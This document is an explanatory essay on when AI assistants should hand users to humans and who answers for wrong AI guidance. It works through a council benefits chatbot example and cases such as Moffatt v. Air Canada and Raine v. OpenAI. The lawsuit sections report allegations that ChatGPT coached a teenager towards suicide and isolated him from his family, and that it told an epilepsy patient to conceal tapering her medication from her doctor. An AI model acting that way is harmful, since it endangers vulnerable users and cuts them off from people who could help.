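OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (May 2026) describes an option for adult users to name a friend, relative or carer whom the company may alert if the user seems to be at serious risk of self-harm. The contact has to accept the invitation within a week. If automated monitoring later flags a conversation, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify the contact and suggests ways to start talking to them. Trained staff then review the situation, and OpenAI aims to complete this review in under an hour. If the staff judge that there may be a serious concern, the contact receives a short message that gives the general reason and encourages them to check in, without details or transcripts of the chat.

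OpenAI's help page *Trusted contacts in ChatGPT* says staff will review a conversation under this feature only if the user has received a warning. This is a valuable safeguard because the user learns about the review before the contact hears anything. The page also says the feature is not an emergency service. Each account can have only one contact, and the feature isn't available to work or school accounts.

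The feature doesn't fit neatly into any of the four kinds of help. Someone at OpenAI reads the conversation but doesn't take it over, and the contact who then gets in touch with the user hasn't read it. This protects the user's privacy, but the contact has to begin with "Are you all right?" and may be asleep or at work when the alert arrives. The feature doesn't help people who have nobody to nominate, and it wouldn't help the carer, whose problem is a benefit rule that her friends are unlikely to know.

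### What a human adds

For someone in distress, a human may offer more than better information. In *Chaplains' Reflections on the Design and Usage of AI for Conversational Care*, Wester, Cox and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 university chaplains in Denmark, Finland, Norway and Sweden. Each chaplain built chatbots for imagined students, including one who was grieving and one struggling with faith, then discussed how the chatbots compared with a chaplain.

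The chaplains' main objections applied even when a chatbot's advice was correct. One said he could read a student a chatbot's answer about finding meaning and it would be correct, but the student would be disappointed because it could have come from a self-help book. Several said that chatbots replied too quickly and at too much length. Chaplains leave silences and notice what a student avoids talking about. One described what a human adds as "getting help to carry" something, and another said that a chatbot can give any kind of information without taking responsibility for it.

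Chaplains have a professional interest in the value of human presence, and Wester and colleagues didn't ask any students. The study therefore describes what the chaplains think they provide, but it can't show that students do better with them. One chaplain said that young people who had already talked to Snapchat's AI still came for counselling, which suggests that the chatbot wasn't enough for some of them.

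The carer might welcome a sympathetic officer, but she mainly needs someone who can answer for the council. Even a brisk officer who confirms that pay of 210 would end her benefit helps her more than a kind one who only reads out the assistant's reply, because the first takes responsibility for the answer in a way that the assistant can't. So the council should have people trained to listen handle escalations about distress, and people who know the rules handle those about benefits.

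### The number of false alarms

Some people who need a human won't ask for one, so the system has to look for them. Suppose an assistant has 1 million conversations in a month, and 1,000 of them need a human. Its detector catches 90% of those (its sensitivity) and correctly ignores 99% of the others (its specificity). It correctly flags 900 conversations and misses 100. It also flags 1% of the other 999,000, which adds 9,990 false alerts. Only 900 of the 10,890 alerts, about 8%, are correct.

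In general, the share of alerts that are correct is

(n × s) / (n × s + (1 − n) × (1 − f))

where n is the share of conversations that need a human, s is the sensitivity and f is the specificity. When n is tiny, even a small error rate among everyone else swamps the correct alerts.

If a reviewer spends ten minutes on each alert, the month's alerts take 1,815 hours to review. Spread evenly over 30 days, that work would keep two or three reviewers busy around the clock, and the council would need more for busy periods. Reviewers would spend about two hours for each correct alert they find, which is easily worth it if the alert might save a life.

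The council could make the detector stricter. If specificity rose to 99.9% but sensitivity fell to 70%, it would raise 1,699 alerts, about 41% of them correct, and reviewing them would take 283 hours. But the detector would miss 300 people instead of 100. When the risk is suicide, most people would probably rather pay for the extra reviewers.

For benefit questions, the council can make a larger share of alerts correct by checking only conversations in which someone on a benefit asks about extra pay. Suppose there are 2,000 of these, and 100 need an officer. If the original detector were equally accurate here, it would raise 90 correct alerts and 19 false ones, so about 83% would be correct. The assistant could also ask, "Would you like an officer to check this?" Declining takes a second, and nobody has to read the conversation of someone who says no.

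### Why Article 22 rarely covers advice

European law guarantees access to a human in some cases. Article 22 of the GDPR restricts automated decisions, but it applies only to decisions about an individual that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects (Verfassungsblog, 2023). When an organisation relies on a contract or the person's explicit consent to make such a decision, the person can obtain human intervention, give their side and contest the result. PPC Land, a marketing trade site, reports that in a survey of 1,480 Dutch residents, nearly two in five were unaware of the right to human intervention.

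In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually known as the SCHUFA judgment, the EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) widened the meaning of "decision". SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculated the probability that people would repay their debts and passed the scores to lenders. It could argue that the bank decided whether to lend. The court held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the lender drew strongly on it. According to TLT's *SCHUFA case CJEU rules on scope of Article 22*, the court relied on the finding that a poor score led the bank to refuse a loan "in almost all cases". The court was also concerned that people would lack protection, because the bank couldn't explain how the score worked and SCHUFA would have had no duty to.

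In SCHUFA, a third party, the bank, used the score to decide how to treat someone else. The carer made her own choice, so this reasoning fits her case less well, even though she relied heavily on "Yes, take it", much as the bank relied on the score. She would have a much better argument if the benefits office later used the assistant's summary of her chat to end her payment, and almost always followed such summaries.

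The UK's revised rules have the same limit. PPC Land reports that a separate set of EU proposals would change the GDPR's rules on automated decisions, and that the Dutch government objects to the change.

#### Article 86 of the AI Act

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act lets people obtain an explanation of some decisions that a human makes with help from an AI. It applies when an organisation bases a decision on the output of a high-risk system of a kind listed in the Act's Annex III, and the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The explanation must be clear and meaningful, and must cover the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

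*Understanding Right to Explanation and Automated Decision-Making* (Douglas, 2025) lists Article 86 among the provisions on human intervention or oversight. But the article gives a right to an explanation and does not require a human to review anything. Like Article 22, it applies only when there is a decision. A system that assessed whether the carer qualifies for her benefit could fall within the Act's list, but an assistant that only advises her about extra hours probably would not.

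It is unclear when the right in Article 86 takes effect. The EU's original text sets the date as 2 August 2026, and SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI* says the EU's 2026 amendments kept that as the Act's general start date. But the amendments postponed the rules for high-risk systems in Annex III until 2 December 2027, according to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a page from Slovenia's communications regulator, AKOS. On a literal reading, Article 86 may already apply, but it covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that define those systems don't apply yet. Until a court or the European Commission settles this, it would be unwise to count on the right before December 2027.

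### Laws that apply to the conversation itself

Other laws apply to conversations even when no decision is made. Since January 2026, California has required companion chatbots to refer users who express suicidal thoughts to crisis services, as Nepal and colleagues note. New York has a similar law. All 17 chatbots in that study gave a referral in every conversation, but Nepal and colleagues point out that current laws don't specify what to do after a refusal. So a company could comply even if its chatbot drops the subject one message later. California's definition of a companion chatbot also excludes customer service bots, so it wouldn't cover a council's assistant.

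China has considered a stronger duty. It published draft rules on human-like AI services in December 2025, and rules on these services took effect in July 2026. The draft would have required a human to take over the conversation, instead of the service giving a phone number, when a user explicitly talked about suicide or self-harm. The provider would also have had to contact a guardian or emergency contact. A duty triggered by explicit statements is easier to staff than one triggered by any sign of distress because it should produce fewer false alerts, but it would miss people who only hint.

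Customer-service laws come closer to the carer's problem. A Spanish law from December 2025 requires large companies and many providers of essential services to let customers speak to a person when they ask, and gives them a year to adapt. An EU directive on financial services sold at a distance, which has applied since June 2026, covers advice-like conversations more directly. If a firm uses online tools such as chatbots to explain a product, the customer can insist on human intervention before signing the contract and, in justified cases, after signing.

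Someone who asks a lender's chatbot whether a loan suits them can therefore reach a person while the answer still matters. The carer has no equivalent, because the council isn't selling her anything. Public bodies could adopt the same rule for questions about benefits and taxes. The rule would need to guarantee a person with access to the record and the authority to answer. Otherwise, a council could comply by connecting her to call centre staff who read from the same assistant.

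### Whether human review is worth having

A human reviewer may just agree with the machine. The SCHUFA case suggests how this can happen, since a bank that refuses a loan almost every time the score is poor adds very little judgement of its own. A high rate of agreement doesn't prove that people are deferring blindly, because the bank could have been right to rely on the scores. But a reviewer has strong reasons to approve an assistant's reply if they see its confident answer first, have 40 cases waiting, and must write a justification only when they disagree.

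The council can measure whether seeing the assistant's answer first makes reviewers miss errors by mixing replies it knows to be wrong into their work. Half the reviewers see the assistant's answer at the start, and half see it only after working out their own. If the first group corrects 55 of 100 wrong replies and the second corrects 85, the council should hide the assistant's answer until reviewers have worked out their own, and should judge reviewers on the errors they catch instead of how quickly they close cases.

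Reviewers also need a precise question. In DistressBench, three clinicians agreed reasonably well on whether a final reply met specific criteria, scoring 0.64, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. When they judged safety turn by turn in the same conversations, their agreement fell to about 0.03. Officers are therefore likely to disagree on whether a reply was good advice, but nearly all of them should agree on whether it told her that pay of 210 would end her benefit.

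Human review is expensive, but less so than it looks if the council reserves it for the right cases. At 30 an hour, the two hours of work behind each correct alert in the detection example cost about 60, which is what the carer loses in one week. Having the assistant state the earnings limit every time would cost even less because it needs no reviewer. The council should use officers' time for questions that a fixed rule can't settle, such as whether irregular pay counts as above the limit.

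A live transfer, like a review, can come too late to help. If no officer will be free before the carer has to answer her employer, the assistant should tell her so and suggest that she ask for more time. It should also offer to have someone ring her back, so that she can close the window without losing her place in the queue. A long queue gives the council an incentive to hide the option of a transfer, but it doesn't justify doing so.

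The strongest objection is that some people don't want a human at all. *Emotional Support with Conversational AI* (Huang, Stodolska and Sultana, 2026) examines Reddit discussions in which people explained why they took emotional problems to chatbots. They valued being able to talk at any time, staying anonymous, not being judged and not burdening anybody. Reddit users don't represent everyone, but these reasons are believable, and an unexpected handover would take away several of these benefits. In the detection example, a stranger would read something private from 9,990 people who didn't need help. Others might hear about this and stop mentioning their problems, which would make those problems harder to detect.

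For ordinary guidance, the assistant should transfer a conversation only with the person's agreement. It should show the carer the summary it will send, say which team will receive it, and let her remove her relative's diagnosis before an officer sees it. A transfer without agreement is justified only by a serious risk to life, the same exception that applies to using memory someone has turned off. Even then, the system should tell the person what is happening if it can do so safely, as OpenAI's feature does, and share only what the helper needs.

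### What an appeal could give the carer

Suppose the carer appeals six weeks after her benefit stopped, when she has lost 360. The reviewer can't reverse the decision, because the benefits office applied the rule correctly. But the reviewer can find that the council's advice was wrong and tell her in writing which part. That letter would help her explain to her employer why she needs to cut her hours, and an ombudsman could use it as a starting point if she takes the matter further.

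The reviewer can also help with what she does next. If her employer agrees to reduce her pay to 200 and the benefit resumes, she will have 280 a week instead of 210. An officer with the right authority could reopen her claim that day, so she doesn't wait another month for a new application. If she has to give notice before changing her hours, the reviewer should include the notice period when working out her loss.

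Whether the person gets the 360 back depends on the reviewer's powers. The council could let reviewers approve small payments on their own when the bad advice is in the log and the person can show that she acted on it. If she says she would have taken the job anyway for the experience, the advice didn't cause the loss, and a smaller payment or none may be fair. If the reviewer can only apologise, she will know what went wrong but will have to file a complaint or sue to get the money back.

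## Who answers for wrong or harmful guidance

If the reviewer can't repay the 360 the carer has lost, the carer has to claim it from someone else. The council put its name on the assistant, but a supplier built it using a model that an AI company had trained. All three made choices that could have led the assistant to answer "Yes, take it."

### What each party controls

| Party | What it controls | How it could have caused the mistake |
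|---|---|---|
| Provider | The model's training, testing and updates | The model drops warnings when someone prefers short answers |
| Supplier | The hidden instructions, memory, document search and logs | It let stored preferences affect questions about money |
| Council | The benefit rules supplied to the assistant, and the decision to launch or withdraw it | It never tested questions about the earnings limit |
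| Benefits officer, if one is involved | The advice the officer confirms | The officer approved the reply without checking the rule |
| Carer | Her question, what she reveals and what she does | She might not have mentioned her benefit |

An AI system has no legal capacity to answer for anything, so Constantino (2025) argues in *Accountable AI* that the people who develop and deploy it must answer for it. The EU's AI Act takes this approach to high-risk systems, requiring developers to document them, build in record-keeping and make them accurate, and deployers to oversee them in use. Constantino thinks the duty of human oversight has to apply to both developers and deployers, since a council can't supervise a system that gives it no means of control. The carer's assistant is probably not high-risk under the Act, but the same division of duties would suit it.

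When several parties share responsibility, all of them may escape it. Suppose the carer would have received the warning if the provider had trained the model better, if the supplier had kept her notes out of the answer, or if the council had required every reply about pay to state the earnings limit. Each organisation can truthfully point to another that could have prevented the mistake, and all three can add that she made the decision herself. If a complaints body accepts all these excuses, the carer is left without a remedy.

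The simplest solution is for the council to owe her the whole 360 and then recover what it can from the supplier. She dealt only with the council and can't see its contracts. A small council may have little bargaining power with a large AI company, but it has more than she does, and it can decide not to launch the service.

A professional who passes on an AI's answer should be responsible for it too. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), a US judge fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 after they relied on court cases ChatGPT had invented. If a benefits officer confirms the assistant's reply, the council can't later treat it as mere computer output.

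### Responsibility in the terms of service

Providers' contracts with consumers put much of the responsibility on the user. *Terms of (Ab)Use* (Pandit, Blankvoort and colleagues, 2026) examined the terms for ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Copilot, DeepSeek and Mistral's Le Chat from an EU consumer's position, using 21 documents archived in November 2025. Two people checked each service's terms against 59 questions, and one experienced annotator settled their 86 disagreements.

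All six services made users solely responsible for keeping outputs within the provider's rules, and liable for those outputs, particularly if a third party complained. None of the services accepted liability for outputs or promised that they would be accurate. Users who broke the rules could lose their accounts, but none of the terms explained how users could control what the model produced. Pandit and colleagues point out that the user supplies only part of the input, because the company adds hidden instructions, and that the company also controls the model.

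Clauses that make a user liable to third parties matter if somebody publishes a false accusation that a chatbot wrote. Someone who loses money by following a chatbot's advice is more likely to be affected by disclaimers about accuracy, which may deny the user compensation. Pandit and colleagues think several of the terms may be unfair under EU consumer law. A court would have to decide that, but companies can't assume that every clause they write is enforceable.

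The study covered only consumer services and did not examine their advertising, which could lead users to expect things that the terms disclaim. Some of the terms or policies for Claude, Le Chat and ChatGPT have since changed, though the researchers' preliminary check suggests that several of the main problems remain. The carer hasn't agreed to any of these terms, because she uses the council's assistant. They still matter to her indirectly, because if the supplier accepts similar terms from the provider and passes them on to the council, the council may have nobody to recover her 360 from.

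### Moffatt v. Air Canada

The best-known ruling on a chatbot's wrong advice is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small claim decided by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. After Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, Moffatt used the airline's website to book flights between Vancouver and Toronto. Its chatbot advised that a passenger who had already travelled could claim a reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. But the reply linked to a page stating that the airline gave no such discount after travel. Moffatt applied within a week of booking the first flight, and the airline refused. An employee later admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words".

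Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Tribunal member Christopher Rivers said this in effect treated the chatbot as a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called the argument "a remarkable submission". He held that the airline was responsible for all the information on its website, whether it came from a fixed page or a chatbot.

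Moffatt's claim was for negligent misrepresentation. Moffatt had to show that the airline owed a duty of care, that it carelessly made an untrue or misleading statement, and that Moffatt reasonably relied on the statement and lost money as a result. Rivers found that the airline owed this duty because Moffatt was its customer. He rejected the argument that the linked page was enough, because customers had no reason to check one part of the website against another. He also accepted that Moffatt would not have flown at short notice for the full fare.

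The tribunal ordered the airline to pay C$812.02, made up of C$650.88 in damages, C$36.14 in interest and C$125 in fees. (The damages should have been C$670.88 on the tribunal's own figures. It made two addition errors of C$10 each, both at Moffatt's expense.)

Moffatt won partly because of a screenshot of the chatbot's reply. The airline supplied no information about how the chatbot worked. It relied on a contract but didn't produce the relevant part, so Rivers held that it hadn't proved that defence. It also offered no evidence of what the bereavement fare would have been, and Rivers inferred that such evidence wouldn't have helped its case.

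The ruling has limited authority. Business Law Today notes that it isn't a court decision, and the legal scholar Steve Hedley (2024), in an email headed *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, described it as low-level and rather superficially analysed. In the same discussion, Kelvin Low asked what the missing contract terms were and whether they could be enforced against a consumer. The tribunal didn't have to decide whether they could, so a better-prepared company could still try using its contract terms as a defence.

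The council could also dispute that it owed the carer the same duty, because she is a resident using a public service, not a customer buying a ticket. And since "Yes, take it" doesn't misstate a rule, she would have to argue that a recommendation from her council implies that the council knows of no benefit rule that would make her poorer. That argument seems reasonable, but *Moffatt* doesn't establish it.

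### Garcia v. Character Technologies and Raine v. OpenAI

The main lawsuits against AI companies concern much graver harm, and none of the rulings so far decides whether a chatbot caused it.

In October 2024, Megan Garcia sued over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, alleging that Character.AI, a service he had used to talk to chatbot characters, had contributed to his death. At an early stage, the judge let most of her claims proceed and rejected the company's argument that the First Amendment protected the chatbot's output, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025). The ruling did not decide whether her claims were true.

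A court filing of 7 January 2026 shows that Garcia then reached a settlement with Character.AI, its two founders and Google. The defendants also settled four other cases (Duffy, *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms*). The agreements were "in principle" (Nolan, 2026, *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides*). The court dismissed Garcia's case and gave the parties 90 days to finalise the settlement or reopen the case for good cause (JURIST, *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide*). A settlement may compensate a family, but it produces no finding about what went wrong that other families could use.

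Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in August 2025 over the death of their 16-year-old son, Adam, alleging that ChatGPT had coached him towards suicide and isolated him from his family. The case, *Raine v. OpenAI*, is still pending. One of the Raines' claims is strict product liability, as *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) describes. This would make OpenAI liable for harm from a defective product even if the company had been careful.

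OpenAI denies causing the death. It told the court that ChatGPT had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times and that he had described having suicidal thoughts years before he used it, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025). It also blamed his "misuse, unauthorized use, unintended use" of the product, as quoted in Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides*. This defence uses the terms of service against the person who was harmed, and it is hard to accept when the alleged misuse is a distressed teenager talking about suicide, which a company with so many users should expect.

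The court orders in *Raine* have mostly been about procedure. In *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), the San Francisco Superior Court grouped *Raine* with 11 other cases on 3 February, despite the Raines' opposition, and paused them all until a coordinating judge took over. MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026) reports that Judge Ethan Schulman approved the plaintiffs' team of lead lawyers in August. The group had grown to 33 cases by 1 December, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026).

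Whether strict liability applies depends partly on whether a chatbot is a product. OpenAI argued in another case that ChatGPT isn't one (Field, 2026, *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*). If courts agree, claimants will generally have to prove negligence or find another legal basis, which is harder when the company holds the records.

#### A claim about medical advice

A newer case is closer to ordinary guidance. The parents of Bowen Wan, who had epilepsy, allege that ChatGPT designed a roughly 25-day schedule for stopping her seizure medication and told her not to mention the reduction to her doctor. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication* reports that she died in February 2026, two days after her last dose. *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* (Field, 2026) reports her parents'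 claim that ChatGPT was effectively practising medicine without a licence. The allegations are unproven. OpenAI called the situation heartbreaking and said she had used a model it has since discontinued.

Her parents' lawyers point to OpenAI's published rules for its models. Under these rules, users can't override the refusal to reproduce copyrighted text, but the guidance on regulated medical advice carries less weight. This is good evidence that OpenAI can set firm limits, but not that it should ban all medication advice, because a ban could also stop someone from learning that two medicines are dangerous together. A narrower rule against helping users plan to come off prescribed medicine without a doctor would better fit the alleged failure.

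Public authorities can also sue on behalf of many people at once, which is more practical than expecting every injured user to find a lawyer. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes how eight US state attorneys general filed coordinated but separate suits against OpenAI on 14 October 2026.

### New York City's business chatbot

New York City launched a chatbot in October 2023 to help business owners understand its rules. In March 2024 The Markup, a news organisation, found that businesses would break the law by following some of its advice. For example, it told users that employers could take part of workers' tips and that landlords could refuse tenants who paid with housing vouchers. The city kept the chatbot online as a pilot and relied on warnings that it could be wrong. Mayor Zohran Mamdani, who took office in January 2026, announced that he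 would close it, calling it unusable and citing its cost.

The chatbot stayed online for almost two years after there was evidence that it gave bad answers. Withdrawing it prevents new ones, but doesn't correct the advice a restaurant owner already received or repay the workers whose tips the owner took. A warning on the page doesn't help those workers either, since they never used the chatbot.

Australia's automated Robodebt scheme compared welfare recipients' records with their annual tax data and demanded repayment of supposed overpayments. It miscalculated debts and left people to prove that they owed nothing. According to Constantino, the Federal Court ruled the scheme unlawful in November 2019 and ordered the government to return the money it had collected unlawfully. Because Robodebt issued debts, there were demands for a court to overturn and payments to return. When a public body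 gives bad guidance, it may not know who acted on it unless it keeps records and looks for those people.

### The EU's revised Product Liability Directive

The revised Product Liability Directive applies to products that companies place on the EU market after 9 December 2026. It treats software, including AI systems, as a product, whether it runs on a device or in the cloud. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. The manufacturer can also be liable for defects that arise after the sale from updates under its control, and it can't exclude its liability to the injured person by contract.

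Three of its rules on evidence would help someone harmed by a chatbot:

- A claimant who presents enough facts to make the claim plausible can ask the court to order the company to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets.
- The court must presume that the product was defective if the company fails to disclose that evidence, if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm, or if an obvious malfunction caused the damage.
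- If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the court must presume a defect, a causal link or both, provided the claimant shows that what it presumes is likely.

The company can rebut any of these presumptions. They would matter most in a case like Wan's, where the family can't inspect the model.

The directive may not cover bad advice, because its recitals exclude information from the meaning of "product". The EU's Court of Justice decided a similar question under the old directive in 2021. A newspaper column had recommended grated horseradish for pain and told readers to leave it on for two to five hours instead of minutes, and a reader injured her foot. The court held that the wrong advice didn't make the newspaper a defective product. An AI company could argue that a chatbot's answer is also information. A claimant could reply that the newspaper only carried the advice,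 whereas the AI software generated it, so the defect is in the software. The claimant's argument seems better, but the courts haven't settled the question.

Even if the carer won that argument, she couldn't use the directive, because it doesn't bind the UK or cover a purely financial loss such as 60 a week. It covers death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm) and certain damage to property and data. She would need to rely on negligence, a public complaints system or a promise of compensation from the council.

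### A duty of loyalty

Product liability concerns unsafe products, but an adviser can also do harm by serving someone else's interests. The legal scholar Jack Balkin has proposed treating companies that collect sensitive information from people who depend on them as "information fiduciaries". They would owe users duties of care, confidentiality and loyalty, as doctors and lawyers do. Neil Richards and Woodrow Hartzog propose a duty of loyalty that would stop companies from designing products or using data against the best interests of people who trust them. In *AI Loyalty* (2020), Aguirre, Dempsey and colleagues apply the idea to AI assistants. They argue that designers should minimise conflicts of interest, disclose those that remain and put the user's interests first.

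Lina Khan and David Pozen object that a company's directors already owe duties to its shareholders. They argue that a company that profits by holding users' attention or selling access to them can't be loyal to both users and shareholders, and that a vague promise of loyalty might distract lawmakers from stronger measures. Balkin replies that companies owe shareholders profit only within the law, so a statute could put users first. Law firms, for example, make money while owing duties to their clients.

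Balkin's reply addresses the legal conflict, but a general duty of loyalty would be hard to enforce because people can rarely detect a divided loyalty from a single answer. A ban on particular conflicts of interest, such as a fee that a supplier pays for each resident who accepts extra work, would be easier to enforce.

Loyalty alone wouldn't have protected the carer, because a completely loyal assistant can still be wrong. If nobody profited from telling her "Yes, take it", she needs the council to owe her a duty of care, which would require it to take reasonable steps to make its advice accurate and complete.

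### Turning responsibility into duties

Someone at the council should own the assistant, and their name or office should appear on its page. The owner must be able to withdraw the service the same day without the supplier's agreement. Suppose 400 people a week ask about extra pay, a fault affects 100 of the answers, and ten of those people act on the advice and lose 60 a week each. They lose 600 in the first week. If the fault continues, ten more people start losing money each week, and the total loss reaches 6,000 after four weeks. The owner can stop the assistant from answering only the questions about pay, and send people who ask them to an officer while staff investigate.

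The council should also keep a register of known faults, near misses and what the council did about them. It should record a fault even if nobody has lost money, such as when an officer spots the missing earnings limit during a transfer. The council should check that its contracts allow it to publish the entries. Pandit and colleagues found that Mistral's terms barred customers from reporting a serious incident to an authority unless AI law required it. A public body shouldn't accept a clause like that.

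An outside auditor can look for faults that nobody has reported. If 2% of answers about pay lack the warning, a random sample of 150 of those answers has about a 95% chance of including at least one without it. The auditor has to choose the sample, because a supplier could pick its best answers. The auditor's fee shouldn't depend on the result. The council should publish the findings with a date for fixing each fault.

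Besides notifying everyone who received the wrong advice, the council should compensate those who lost money. *Moffatt* provides a sensible measure, which is to put people where they would have been without the bad advice. For the carer, this is 60 a week until she can reasonably undo the decision. If she complains after six weeks and must give two weeks' notice to reduce her hours, she should get 480.

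Promising compensation could make councils nervous about offering an assistant at all, and people who can't reach an adviser would lose a useful service. But if a council refuses compensation, the losses fall on residents, who are less able to bear them and can't repair the system. The council can limit its costs by testing high-stakes questions before launch, restricting the assistant to topics it can support, and insuring against the remaining errors.

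### What a record of an answer must contain

None of these duties work if the council can't establish what the assistant wrote and why. The system therefore has to save the basis of a complaint record when it answers, before anyone complains: the question and reply, the model version, the hidden instructions, and the documents and stored notes in the model's input. To reconstruct the answer, the council also needs

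- the earlier part of the conversation
- the model's settings, including those that control how much answers vary
- the results from any other tool the system used
- where each stored note came from
- any change that a safety filter or a person made before the reply appeared.

The final reply alone would prove that the carer received bad advice, but not whether her notes, an old benefit page or a model update caused it. The record must include her notes as they were that day, because she may since have corrected or deleted them.

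With this record, the council can rerun the question under the same conditions, but only while the model is still available. OpenAI removed GPT-4o, the model in the Wan case, from ChatGPT's consumer app the day after Wan died, according to IBTimes UK. The council's contract should therefore require that retired versions remain available for testing for as long as people can complain.

Rules on record-keeping also determine who loses when evidence is missing. Moffatt had a screenshot, but most people don't save their chats in case they later need to sue. The EU directive presumes a defect when a company fails to disclose relevant evidence it holds. But a company that routinely deletes its logs after a few days may be able to avoid that presumption because it has nothing to disclose. A better rule would require companies to keep the record for a set period and count a missing record against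 them.

### Keeping evidence when someone wants deletion

A record detailed enough to investigate bad advice also contains private information about somebody's life. The carer may want her relative's diagnosis and her remarks about stress deleted, but an investigator needs to know whether they changed the answer.

| Option | What remains after she asks for deletion | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
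| Short retention | The full record, until a fixed date | The harm may appear after that date |
| Restricted access | A sealed record that only investigators can open | Staff could misuse it, or a court could order its release |
| A copy held by the carer | Her own record, and no text at the council | She may lose it, and the council can't search for others affected |
| A technical record only | Model and document versions, without her words or identity | It can't prove what the assistant told her |

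How long records should be kept depends on how long mistakes take to surface. Suppose 30% of people misled about the earnings limit discover it within 30 days and 95% within six months. If the council deletes its records after 30 days, 70% will lose the evidence before they know they need it. Six months would be reasonable here, and the AI Act also requires organisations to keep logs from high-risk systems for at least that long. Records of tax advice may need to be kept longer, because a mistake might not surface until the next annual return.

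Restricted access makes that period easier to justify. The sealed record should be separate from the assistant's memory so it can't influence later advice. Two people should have to approve opening it, and the system should log each use. The fraud team shouldn't have access just because the record might be interesting.

The carer's own copy needs protection against alteration, or the council could claim that she had edited it. The system can add a digital signature, a code that only the council can create and that no longer matches if anybody changes the text. The council could then verify her copy even after deleting its own. But someone she lives with might find the file, so downloading it should be optional.

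These options work well together, but none is enough alone. When the carer asks for deletion, the council should immediately remove the information from the assistant's memory and offer her a signed copy. It should keep the sealed record for six months, then delete her words and identity and keep the technical details. If she wants the sealed record deleted sooner, the council should explain that she may lose evidence for a claim, and then normally respect her choice. It shouldn't encourage early deletion, because it benefits when evidence of its own mistakes disappears. If it already knows the answer was wrong, it should tell her before she chooses.

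### The carer, the council and its supplier

When the carer complains after six weeks, the assistant's owner opens the sealed record, which contains the current benefit rule and both of her notes. Tests with the same model suggest that the notes were the cause. The council pays her 480 to cover the six weeks and her notice period, and stops the assistant from answering questions about pay until the supplier has fixed the fault.

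The council and supplier can then argue about the cost without involving her. The supplier designed the memory system, but the council launched it without testing a question about the earnings limit. Their contract might make the supplier repay 320 and leave the council to pay 160. If the record had shown that the council supplied an outdated benefit rule, the council would pay the full amount. If the supplier had failed to keep the record, the contract should make the supplier pay the full amount, because otherwise it could gain by losing evidence.

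A provider's update could also have caused the fault. If the supplier's contract lets the provider change the model without notice and disclaims the model's accuracy, the supplier may be unable to recover anything from the provider. The supplier should therefore use a version that won't change where it can.

If the council refuses to pay, the carer can, in England, complain to the Local Government and Social Care Ombudsman, usually after complaining to the council. The ombudsman can investigate bad advice and recommend a payment. Its recommendations aren't legally binding, but councils nearly always follow them. She could also bring a small claim for negligence, but she would have to prove that the council owed her a duty of care. The ombudsman is probably the better route for a loss of £480, because it is free and can also recommend that the council look for other people who received the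 same advice.
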